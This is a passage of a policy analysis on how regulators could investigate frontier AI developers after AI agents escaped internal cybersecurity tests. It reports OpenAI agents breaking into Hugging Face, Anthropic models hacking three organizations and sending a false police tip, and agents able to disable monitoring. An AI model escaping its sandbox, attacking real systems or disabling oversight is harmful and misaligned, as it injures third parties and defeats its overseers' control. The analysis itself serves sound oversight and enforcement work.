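A court order could be worth much more. If an order cost the state $1 million a year to supervise and reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by one percentage point, it would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. Even a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would cover the cost. Nobody knows what the real reduction would be, and a badly drafted order might achieve none.

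The order could also cost OpenAI far more than the penalties would. If it delayed a model and cost the company $500 million, the loss would equal the penalties for 100,000 violations by both defendants. Under Posner's formula and the earlier assumptions, a developer with $500 million at stake would spend about $50 million fighting a state that spent $6.4 million, and the state would have a 17% chance of winning. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest OpenAI would pay a large sum to avoid a strict order.

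### OpenAI's reply and its likely defences

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the major AI labs had found, The Vanguard reports. He said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one that it commissioned, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the company had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

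Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have. This does not excuse OpenAI, because a state may sue one company before it sues the others, but it matters more as evidence about safeguards. If the best-run developers all tested their models in much the same way, the state's expert would find it harder to argue that a careful developer would have acted differently. The other labs' problems also hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because it is hard to call a problem a surprise when every major lab has identified it. OpenAI's lawyers will need to show that the other labs identified it only after July.

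The stronger concern is that the lawsuit could discourage disclosure. KQED reported that, as of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and much of California's complaint draws on what OpenAI disclosed. A developer that published nothing would have been harder to sue, although OpenAI could not have kept the whole attack secret because Hugging Face disclosed it first. If other companies respond by publishing less, the state's next case will cost more to investigate. The state could reduce this effect by seeking lower penalties when a company promptly reports its own failures. It could not sensibly promise immunity, because a company could then escape liability for any failure by describing it in a blog post.

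OpenAI may also argue that nuisance law was never meant for software tests, and that California's legislature considered this subject in SB 53 and chose a narrow set of duties. SB 53 leaves other state law intact, which partly answers the second argument. The first argument is less settled, and the state could lose its nuisance claim on it before any expert testifies. The UCL claim about misleading statements would probably survive, but the case would then be narrower and depend less on technical proof.

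The parties will also dispute who was responsible for what the agents did. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Intent could be harder for the state to prove, because California's computer-crime statute punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and no one at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack while it was happening. If the state relies on that statute to show an unlawful practice, a judge may have to decide whether an agent's conduct can satisfy the knowledge requirement for a company.

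A court may address that question first in a private lawsuit. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the computer-crime statute and the UCL. According to National Law Review, OpenAI is contesting the suit and has pointed to its published reports, its decision to slow development and the model it held back for failing to meet its safety standards. A ruling could help or harm the state's case, but the state has no control over how well the nonprofit argues the suit.

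Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal response is not due before mid-December 2026. Until then, its position is known mainly from statements to journalists.

### What the state has yet to do

Bonta's office has completed the first two stages of a case, investigating and filing, in less than four months. It identified a legal theory that covers internal testing, obtained a figure that OpenAI had not published, and sued without waiting for full answers to its subpoena. It also showed some political independence in suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a projected state deficit into a surplus.

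California's lawyers could have written most of the complaint from OpenAI's reports, the company's statements to investigators and press coverage, without analysing logs or testing a model. Engineers may have helped them, but the public record doesn't show it.

Discovery should reveal more about whether the office has technical help. Requests for particular alert logs, network settings and agent transcripts would suggest that it does, while a request for all documents about safety would suggest that it does not know what to look for. The next signs would be which experts it hires and whether they get access to the unreleased model. OpenAI will probably argue that such access endangers trade secrets and security, and a judge is unlikely to grant it until the state has a secure place to work.

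Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce better safeguards through a court order and a fuller account of the attack through discovery. An early settlement could bring better safeguards without that fuller account, and the state would then be supervising test systems it had never examined in detail.

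## Open investigations by the European Commission, the FTC and other states

California is preparing to gather evidence in court, while other authorities are still asking questions. By early December 2026, the European Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic two rounds of formal requests and was reportedly close to opening proceedings against both. The FTC had subpoenaed both companies, and fifteen states had written jointly to OpenAI.

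| Authority | Date | What it asked for | Recipients | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | End of August | Details of security, outside evaluation and monitoring | About ten developers | Analysing replies |
| European Commission | November 6 | Every escape, any effect on the EU, changes made since | OpenAI and Anthropic | Replies received November 24 |
| FTC | October 14 | Documents on incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing | OpenAI and Anthropic, with others to follow | Investigation continuing, no public findings |
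| Fifteen states, led by Iowa | By October 1 | Preservation of records, protection for whistleblowers, a halt to the tests | OpenAI | Five signatories sued on October 14, mainly over ChatGPT |

### What the Commission has asked

The Financial Express reported that both companies had briefed the Commission on their hacking incidents by July 31, two days before its enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect and it could compel them to answer.

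The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, they went out on August 29 in two groups. One dealt with safety. The other asked about compliance with copyright rules and went to developers that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. More than 30 companies received the copyright request, according to Mondaq. But Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen counted about ten companies in the safety group and about 20 in the copyright group, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, so 30 is probably the total for both.

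The safety request covered security, evaluation by outside experts, and monitoring of models after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. A developer could answer by describing its current safeguards without revealing how often they had failed.

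Accounts differ on when the Commission asked about the escapes themselves. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation was under way by October 14, and people who spoke to Bloomberg also said the request was made in October. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on November 9 that the office had sent specific questions about the incidents on November 6.

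The later date, November, fits the other evidence better. The Commission's panel of independent scientists contributed questions to the incident requests after a special meeting on October 9, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The French technology site KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, which would be those of August and November. The October reports may refer to the August request, since the Commission did not name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients until October.

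In November, the office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security practices. They replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek.

Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources, and a Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Ten days is very little time to check two companies' accounts of all their escapes, so a decision to open proceedings in December would probably be based more on suspicion than on technical findings.

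### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations and reviewed 141,006 earlier test runs. It found six problem runs in three incidents, the earliest in April, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

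KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the tests. Claude was supposed to attack simulated targets but had a real internet connection, and it broke into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic said Claude used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Anthropic's failure should be easier to prove than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw, so the Commission would need a security specialist to say whether a careful developer would have prepared for one. Anthropic's case involves a connection that should not have existed, which the Commission could confirm from network settings. It would be harder to decide how much blame Anthropic bears for a mistake by its partner, Irregular. The AI Act makes the model's provider responsible for managing risk, so Anthropic would presumably have to explain how it checked Irregular's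 work.

The review also shows how hard it is for outsiders to find such incidents. Six problem runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would need to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. A network engineer would instead use a computer to search every run's logs for connections to outside addresses, which is quick if the logs are complete. A regulator with one such engineer could check Anthropic's count for far less money than one with a large team of lawyers.

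The count comes from Anthropic and covers only cybersecurity evaluations. In October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic's models had also tried to get into government websites, and that one had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. If those incidents happened outside cybersecurity tests, a review with the same scope would have missed them.

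### What the Commission can see

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press. She said developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic had also had incidents, and that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Members of the scientific panel had told her in October that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

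An unreported incident could give the Commission a fairly simple case. Its staff could compare press reports with the companies' filings and ask why an incident was missing. They would still have to show that it was serious enough to report and find out whether the company had concealed it or never noticed it. If the company's monitoring had missed an escape, the failure would be in the monitoring, which takes more technical work to prove.

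In the spring, the Commission had even less access to the models themselves. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The Commission had not decided which of its bodies would use OpenAI's model, and its spokesperson gave no details of how it would keep the model secure.

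Since August, developers have risked a fine if they refuse to hand over documents or give access to their models. For investigating the Hugging Face attack, the documents are probably more useful. Testing a model today can show what it can do, but investigators need logs and emails from July to learn what happened then and who knew about it.

The Commission does not appear to have used its power under Article 92 to evaluate a model. Its spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information", which is strong evidence that it had not evaluated a model in these two cases. It will have to carry out an evaluation before it can order either company to reduce a systemic risk.

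Virkkunen conceded to TVN24 that models are getting harder to evaluate as they advance, and that evaluating them well takes great expertise and enough time. The Commission therefore accompanied its August requests with guidance for developers on how outside evaluators should test their models. This makes good use of a small office but leaves the Commission dependent on tests that the developers arrange. On November 23, the scientific panel that advises the Commission was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

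In July, the European Commission announced plans for two EU bodies to build a secure platform to test AI for cybersecurity. The platform is meant to help operators in critical sectors use AI safely. It might give EU staff useful practice in defending systems such as power grids, but that is different work from proving how an agent escaped.

Mondaq also describes a power to inspect a provider's premises and interview people, but it applies only in cases about AI systems, not the models inside them. An agent is a model connected to software tools, so the Commission could argue that an agent counts as a system. If that argument failed, investigators might have to proceed without interviews and might never hear an engineer's account of why a connection stayed open.

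### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Act's exclusion for research and testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company meant to test its agents on real targets.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exclusion clearly covers what happened. Bot Mutiny reports that he told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape meant its developer had put it into service. An anonymous Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the attack had affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

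Another route, according to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would rely on Article 55's duty to assess systemic risks from a model's development. The Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence as systemic risks, according to Fortune.

Each reading of the law would give the Commission's technical staff a different job.

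| Reading of the Act | What the Commission would have to show | Technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release is exempt | The model was already on the market | Identify which model, and which version, each agent used |
| An escape ends the exemption | The agents affected the EU market | Match agents' transcripts with victims' logs and trace European customers |
| Poor risk assessment is a breach in itself | The provider should have foreseen and reduced the danger | Compare the assessment with what the provider knew and what other developers did |

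Under the official's reading, if two developers isolated their tests equally badly, the Act would apply only to the one whose agent happened to reach a company with European customers. The Commission would also have to wait for an agent to escape before it could intervene.

The risk-assessment reading avoids both problems and fits Article 55 better. The Commission would still have to explain why the exclusion for testing doesn't apply. A developer could argue that the two provisions are consistent, because the duty begins when a model goes on sale and then covers any danger remaining from its development. On that view, a test of an unreleased model would remain outside the Act. The EU courts have not settled the question.

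Whether the exclusion applies may depend more on the facts about each model than this dispute suggests. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exclusion for that model than for the unreleased one that also took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might answer that it tested a version with the cyber filters switched off, which ordinary customers could not use. Engineers would then have to explain whether the filters were separate software around the same model or OpenAI had trained a different version for the test. They would also have to work out what each model did, because agents running on either one could have found the flaw or broken into the servers.

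The timing of the incidents also causes difficulty for the Commission. Providers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2, 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains. Anthropic's incidents began in April 2026, and the Hugging Face attack took place in July. Both companies could argue that the Commission may not fine them for conduct before August 2. Later incidents would be a safer basis for fines, including the one OpenAI reported in October, in which its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. This may be one reason the Commission asked about every breach and what the companies had changed.

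### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC's investigation began in the summer and covers the whole industry. A senior official told Reuters on September 30 that the agency wanted to uncover the dangers that technology from Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs might pose to consumers. Two weeks later it sent civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands but gave no details of what the agency had asked for.

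According to an anonymous source who spoke to Axios, the FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with some marketing materials, and plans to question the companies' top executives. An FTC demand compels testimony to the agency itself, although CBS News writes that the agency could make the companies testify before Congress.

The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is considering a deception case, in which its lawyers would compare the companies' promises with their incident records. An unfairness case would be harder because it requires injury to consumers, and the known victims of the escaped agents are mostly companies and government bodies. Evidence that agents had taken people's personal data would help show such injury, which may explain the FTC's interest in privacy.

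The FTC may be better placed than California to judge what a careful developer would have done. California is suing one company, so its expert will have to learn about other developers' practices from public documents or from subpoenas that those developers may resist. An agency that investigates the whole industry can ask every developer how it isolates its tests, and so learn whether OpenAI's decision to leave one service connected was unusual.

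The agency also reportedly plans to send demands to third parties. A testing company such as Irregular would be an obvious candidate, because it should have its own records of how it set up the tests. The AI Act's power to request information about general-purpose models applies to their providers, so the Commission would probably have to get Irregular's records through Anthropic.

Whether the FTC will use these advantages depends partly on politics. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House AI task force that, in Engadget's view, was aimed more at promoting American leadership in the industry than at regulating it. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development. FTC investigations are generally confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether this one is making progress.

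### The states

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the fifteen states that wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They argued that the company may have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told OpenAI to preserve all records of the incident, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show that the tests were safe. Reuters names Arkansas as a member of the coalition, but Pennsylvania's list of signatories does not include it.

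A letter cannot force a company to stop testing or hand over documents. The demand to preserve records is probably the most useful part of the states' letter, because it warns OpenAI that a lawsuit is likely. If the company deleted relevant logs after that, a judge could penalize it. The states spent almost nothing on the demand and needed no engineer's help to write it.

Pennsylvania's announcement makes a technical mistake in saying that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. Agents escaped from an internal test of a model that the company had not released. The mistake may be a press officer's and does no harm in a press release, but in a complaint it would give OpenAI's lawyers an easy way to question the state's understanding of the case.

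Alabama signed the letter and also sent OpenAI its own subpoena, demanding the names of employees who had raised safety concerns. This is sensible for an office with few specialists, since an engineer who warned about a weak test environment can explain the weakness and say who ignored the warning. But OpenAI's lawyers would have to compile the list, so managers might learn about complaints they hadn't known of. That risk is in tension with the coalition's demand that OpenAI protect such employees.

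Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska signed the letter and later sued OpenAI with three other states. Florida, another signatory, had already sued in June. These six states can now seek internal documents through discovery, but their suits are mainly about ChatGPT, so OpenAI may object that records of cybersecurity tests are irrelevant. Of the other nine signatories, all but Alabama seem to have taken no public step beyond the letter so far.

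### Shared expertise or repeated work

The authorities are applying different laws to largely the same facts. All of them could use a reliable list of escapes and an account of how each one happened and what the company knew. Suppose analysing the agents' transcripts takes a specialist 500 hours at $600 an hour. One analysis would cost $300,000, or $20,000 each if fifteen states shared it. Fifteen separate analyses would cost $4.5 million and might reach much the same conclusions.

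Repeated requests also take the developer's engineers away from other work. The engineers who can best explain how an agent escaped are often the ones who should be fixing the test environment.

Federal law lets the FTC share material it has obtained with state law enforcers if they agree to keep it confidential. The joint letter shows that the states can coordinate, though signing a letter is much easier than splitting the cost of an expert. In Europe, the Commission acts alone, so 27 national regulators will not each investigate the same escape. Unlike any American state, it also has a scientific panel it can consult, whose members include specialists in evaluating models and in cyberattacks.

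American and European investigators have shown no public sign of sharing evidence or experts. In Lisbon, Virkkunen mentioned the American states' investigations but did not describe any cooperation with them. Cooperation with the FTC could be politically difficult because Trump, as Bloomberg notes, accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. California's attorney general is independent of the White House and might find cooperation easier, but any exchange would have to respect confidentiality rules on both sides.

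One advantage of separate inquiries is that investigators can compare a company's answers. The Commission, for example, can compare OpenAI's list of containment breaches with the more than 80 losses of control that the company reported to California. The numbers could differ for innocent reasons, because an agent can misbehave without leaving its test environment, but a large unexplained difference would be worth investigating. California cannot make this comparison until the Commission publishes or shares OpenAI's reply.

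## Outside experts, private lawyers, audits and easier burdens of proof

An agency that can't hire enough engineers can use outside scientists, or pay private lawyers a share of what they win. Legislators can make developers pay for audits, or write laws that require the agency to prove less. These methods matter most when a safety failure has no victim, because the developer then holds nearly all the evidence.

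Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that, before any new model goes on sale, biologists will spend three weeks testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. To meet a launch date, managers stop the tests after four days. The company then publishes a summary saying it tested the model as its framework requires. Nobody is hurt and journalists hear nothing. Under nuisance law, an attorney general would have to find out that the tests had stopped early, then show that a careful developer would have finished them and that the shortcut endangered the public.

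### Hired experts and public evaluators

In an American lawsuit, each side normally hires its own expert witnesses, as the Justice Department did successfully in its case against Google. In the biology case, an expert could tell the court what three weeks of testing would have shown that four days of testing did not. The expert would probably have to run the missing tests, which requires access to the model.

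The judge also has to accept the expert's method. California's Supreme Court held in 2012 that trial judges must exclude expert opinion based on speculation. An estimate of how much a model would help a terrorist could be challenged as speculative, because there are few real attacks to check it against.

Suitable experts have reasons to refuse the work. A developer's lawyers will usually ask the court to limit who may see the company's secrets, and they may object to anyone who also works for a competitor. An evaluator that depends on developers for early access to their models may hesitate to testify against one of them. A California judge can appoint a neutral expert instead, but would have to choose from the same small group.

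The European Commission is advised by a standing Scientific Panel of 60 independent scientists, who helped write its questions about escaped agents. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert gives the Commission a reason to evaluate the model, which it can appoint panel members to do. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. In the biology case, panel members would know to ask who ran each test, when, and on which version of the model.

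The panel is too new to have much of a record. Its members must be independent of AI providers and keep developers' secrets. A member who finds something alarming in a confidential file can tell the Commission but can't publish it, so the finding may have no effect if the Commission is slow to act.

Government institutes can test models themselves, but the UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. Developers might stop cooperating if it passed confidential results to California's attorney general. Its published reports are safer to use and could show a court what a model was able to do, but not how long the developer's own biologists had spent on it.

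### Private lawyers who work for a share

States have hired private lawyers for very large cases before. In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating smokers, and other states followed. Many hired private firms that paid the costs of the lawsuit and would earn nothing if the state lost. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They had already settled with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota.

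The private firms gave the states far more lawyers than the states' own offices could have spared. Minnesota's side had to read tens of millions of pages of internal documents that the companies were required to hand over. How much of the settlement the private lawyers were responsible for is less clear, because leaked documents had already damaged the companies, which also wanted to end dozens of lawsuits at once.

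Such arrangements can also lead to corruption, because the attorney general decides who gets a very lucrative contract. Dan Morales, the Texas attorney general during the state's tobacco case, later went to prison after trying to steer some of the fees to a friend.

California's Supreme Court decided in 2010 that public bodies may hire private lawyers for a share of the recovery in nuisance cases, as long as government lawyers control the litigation. That lawsuit, over lead paint, began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. Attorney General Rob Bonta could presumably use the same arrangement for his nuisance claim against OpenAI, though he has given no public sign of doing so. Florida has a private firm working on its case against OpenAI, but news reports don't seem to cover how the state pays the firm.

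Hiring private lawyers changes who pays to prove the state's case, but the state still has to prove the same things. A firm that works for a share of the money will also consider how much it could win. In the biology case, SB 53 would allow penalties of up to $1 million each for breaking the framework and for the false summary. If the firm's share were 20%, it would earn at most $400,000. At $600 an hour, that would cover about 670 hours of work, while a contested case would take thousands.

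A court order requiring full tests in future would protect the public better than a fine, but would earn the law firm nothing. If the state sought $2,500 for each of 100,000 people who had read the misleading summary, the firm could make $50 million. It would have a strong reason to focus on counting readers and to recommend a cash settlement that left the tests unchanged. The state can avoid this by paying the firm by the hour, but then it needs the money in advance.

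### Audits

Americans for Responsible Innovation's main complaint about SB 53 is that it lacks verification. The group expects the state to enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases" unless outsiders check what developers do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested, had already recommended a "trust but verify" approach that includes outside evaluation of developers' safety claims and legal protection for the evaluators.

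Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year. Its legislature passed the law, SB 315, in May 2026 by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, but Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York's version required one, when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply.

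As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

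In the biology case, an auditor could compare the test schedule with the promise in the framework. If the report recorded a gap, the attorney general would know which documents to demand and whom to question. California would benefit too, because the developer must publish a redacted version online. Developers will probably write one framework for both states, so a breach an auditor finds under Illinois law could also violate SB 53.

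The Act gives developers several ways to limit what the state learns. The attorney general receives a redacted report, and a request for access also produces only a redacted version. Another provision exempts any unredacted report the attorney general holds from public-records requests, so legislators must have expected the office to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

Developers may also make auditors read documents on company premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. An auditor could then tell a court their conclusions but might have no documents to support them. The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, published reports and false statements, not the separate section on incident reporting. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), however, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally.

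An auditor also has limited time. If the developer released 12 models in a year and the auditor picked three at random to examine closely, the auditor would have a 25% chance of picking the one whose tests stopped early.

The best evidence on audits suggests that who chooses the auditor matters. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment that began in 2009, Esther Duflo and other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. Auditors chosen by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

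Illinois uses none of these methods. It bans linking an auditor's fee to the result, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but an auditor who reports too many problems may still lose the next year's contract. The state could recheck audits with only two or three specialists, who would repeat a small sample of an auditor's work each year without telling the auditor which part.

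California now regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. Its governor signed two bills on the subject in September 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors can't review their own work or use anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

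An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and apply for a job with the company days later.

The audit report goes to the company, not the state, but two provisions could help an investigator. Auditors must keep the papers behind their findings for at least ten years, and the attorney general could subpoena them. Auditors must also say what they couldn't examine. If a report on the biology case said that the developer had withheld its test schedule, the state would know to ask for it.

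The other law, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to use one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The organizations must report every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at particular companies.

SB 813 could make some cases harder for the state. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show the court a clean audit, and the state would have to explain what the auditor had missed. In the biology case, a claim that the summary was false might fall outside this rule because it isn't about harm caused by the model.

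### Insiders and incident reports

The tobacco cases depended on insiders as well as lawyers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's internal documents, which reached journalists in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, later testified about what its executives knew, which outsiders could not have learned by testing cigarettes.

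Such successes are weak evidence of how often insiders come forward. Financial rewards may encourage more of them to do so. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion. SB 53 offers no such reward, and a share of its $1 million penalties would be a weak incentive for an engineer who owns several million dollars of the company's stock.

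The state laws mainly protect employees from retaliation. In California, covered employees can sue an employer that punishes them and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois adds an anonymous reporting channel inside the company, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors and senior managers. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that employees can also use the Illinois attorney general's hotline, and that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

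Illinois defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A staff biologist in the invented case would probably qualify, but an outside contractor's biologist might not. The project manager who knew why the launch date mattered might not qualify either. Illinois partly fills this gap by amending its general whistleblower law to protect people who report violations of the new Act in good faith.

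An insider can tell the agency what it would otherwise have to search for. The biologist, for example, could say that the tests stopped on the fourth day and name the manager who stopped them. The state would still want the emails and the schedule, because the company's lawyers might portray a single witness as disgruntled or mistaken.

Mandatory reports can alert regulators to incidents without a whistleblower having to come forward. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency within 72 hours. If someone is in imminent danger, developers must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The first report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, so it gives investigators a lead but not much proof.

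Illinois uses the same narrow definition of an incident as California, and a test that ends early doesn't meet it. A broader reporting duty would give regulators more information but also more reports to read. If developers had to report every test that departed from plan, a team of eight could spend most of its time on trivial changes and overlook an important one.

### Laws that leave less to prove

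Legislators can reduce an agency's need for experts by changing the question a court has to answer. The table shows how this would work in the biology case.

| Legal rule | What the agency has to prove | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | Stopping the tests early unreasonably endangered the public | California and other states |
| Duty to follow one's own framework | The framework promised three weeks and the tests lasted four days | California; Illinois from 2028 |
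| Duty to keep test records | The records are missing | Only partly covered by the state laws |
| Penalty for an incomplete answer | The agency asked how long the tests lasted and the developer left it out | The EU |
| Duty to demonstrate safety before release | The developer released the model without approval | Drugs and cars, but not frontier models in the EU or US |

The duty to follow a published framework is the most useful of these to an American agency today, because a lawyer with the framework and the schedule could prove a breach without knowing any biology. But the developer writes the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 would let a company say it does "essentially nothing" about a risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

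In the biology case, the company could have changed its promise from three weeks of tests to four days just before the launch. Illinois would require it to publish the change and a justification, but allows 30 days, by which time customers would already be using the model. The duty also treats careful companies harshly, because a developer that promises three weeks of tests and delivers two has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate" tests and runs them for a day may not have.

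A minimum standard would fix this. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable safety protocols and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. But the state would again need experts to prove that four days of testing was unreasonable. Legislators could avoid that by requiring three weeks of testing by law, although a fixed number would soon be out of date.

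Record-keeping duties would help because companies generally have to preserve evidence only once they should expect a lawsuit. A statute could require them to keep records from the day of a test. The California and Illinois laws already require companies to keep the full text of redacted documents, but that might not include daily test logs. Storing logs is cheap compared with training a model, so this seems to me the easiest improvement.

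The EU already fines companies in other fields for giving regulators incorrect or misleading answers. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission later found that automatic matching had been possible at the time and that Facebook's staff had known it. In 2017 it fined the company €110 million without having to prove that the merger had harmed anyone.

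The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over model providers, but the power works only if the Commission can tell that an answer is incomplete. In the Facebook case, WhatsApp helped the Commission by publicly announcing in 2016 that it might link the accounts. The developer in the biology case would make no such announcement, so the Commission would need an insider, an auditor or a second set of records to catch the omission. A fine for a false answer also wouldn't make the developer finish the tests.

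The most drastic change is to require the developer to demonstrate safety. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, much as Volkswagen needed the EPA's certificates to sell its cars. An agency that can require this proof can wait for it, and the delay hurts the company more than the agency.

But the agency has to understand what the developer shows it. Reviewers judge new drugs using clinical trials, whose methods scientists have refined for decades, but there is no comparable test for whether a frontier model is safe. An agency without specialists would have to approve models on trust or hold them up for no good reason. A company can also get a certificate by cheating the test, as Volkswagen did.

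Courts can also shift the burden of proof after harm occurs. A new EU directive on defective products, which covers software sold from December 9, 2026, lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company doesn't disclose evidence as ordered. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These presumptions help injured people who sue for compensation, not regulators seeking fines. Extending them to fines would be difficult because companies facing fines in the EU are presumed innocent.

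All the rules that are easy to enforce may lead developers to put paperwork ahead of safety. If an agency mostly checks documents, a developer that can afford ten more employees may reduce its legal risk more by hiring report writers than by hiring biologists. The agency may also come to prefer such cases, as the FTC Posner described did with fur and textile labels. In the biology case, a company could run all three weeks of tests badly and face no legal risk under such a rule as long as it recorded every day of them. Someone would have to repeat a few of the tests to discover that they were done badly.

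### Whether private bodies should do the checking

If government will always be short of specialists, it could leave most of the checking to private bodies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government commission license several such bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, they could not be sued in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) when customers misused their models. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection.

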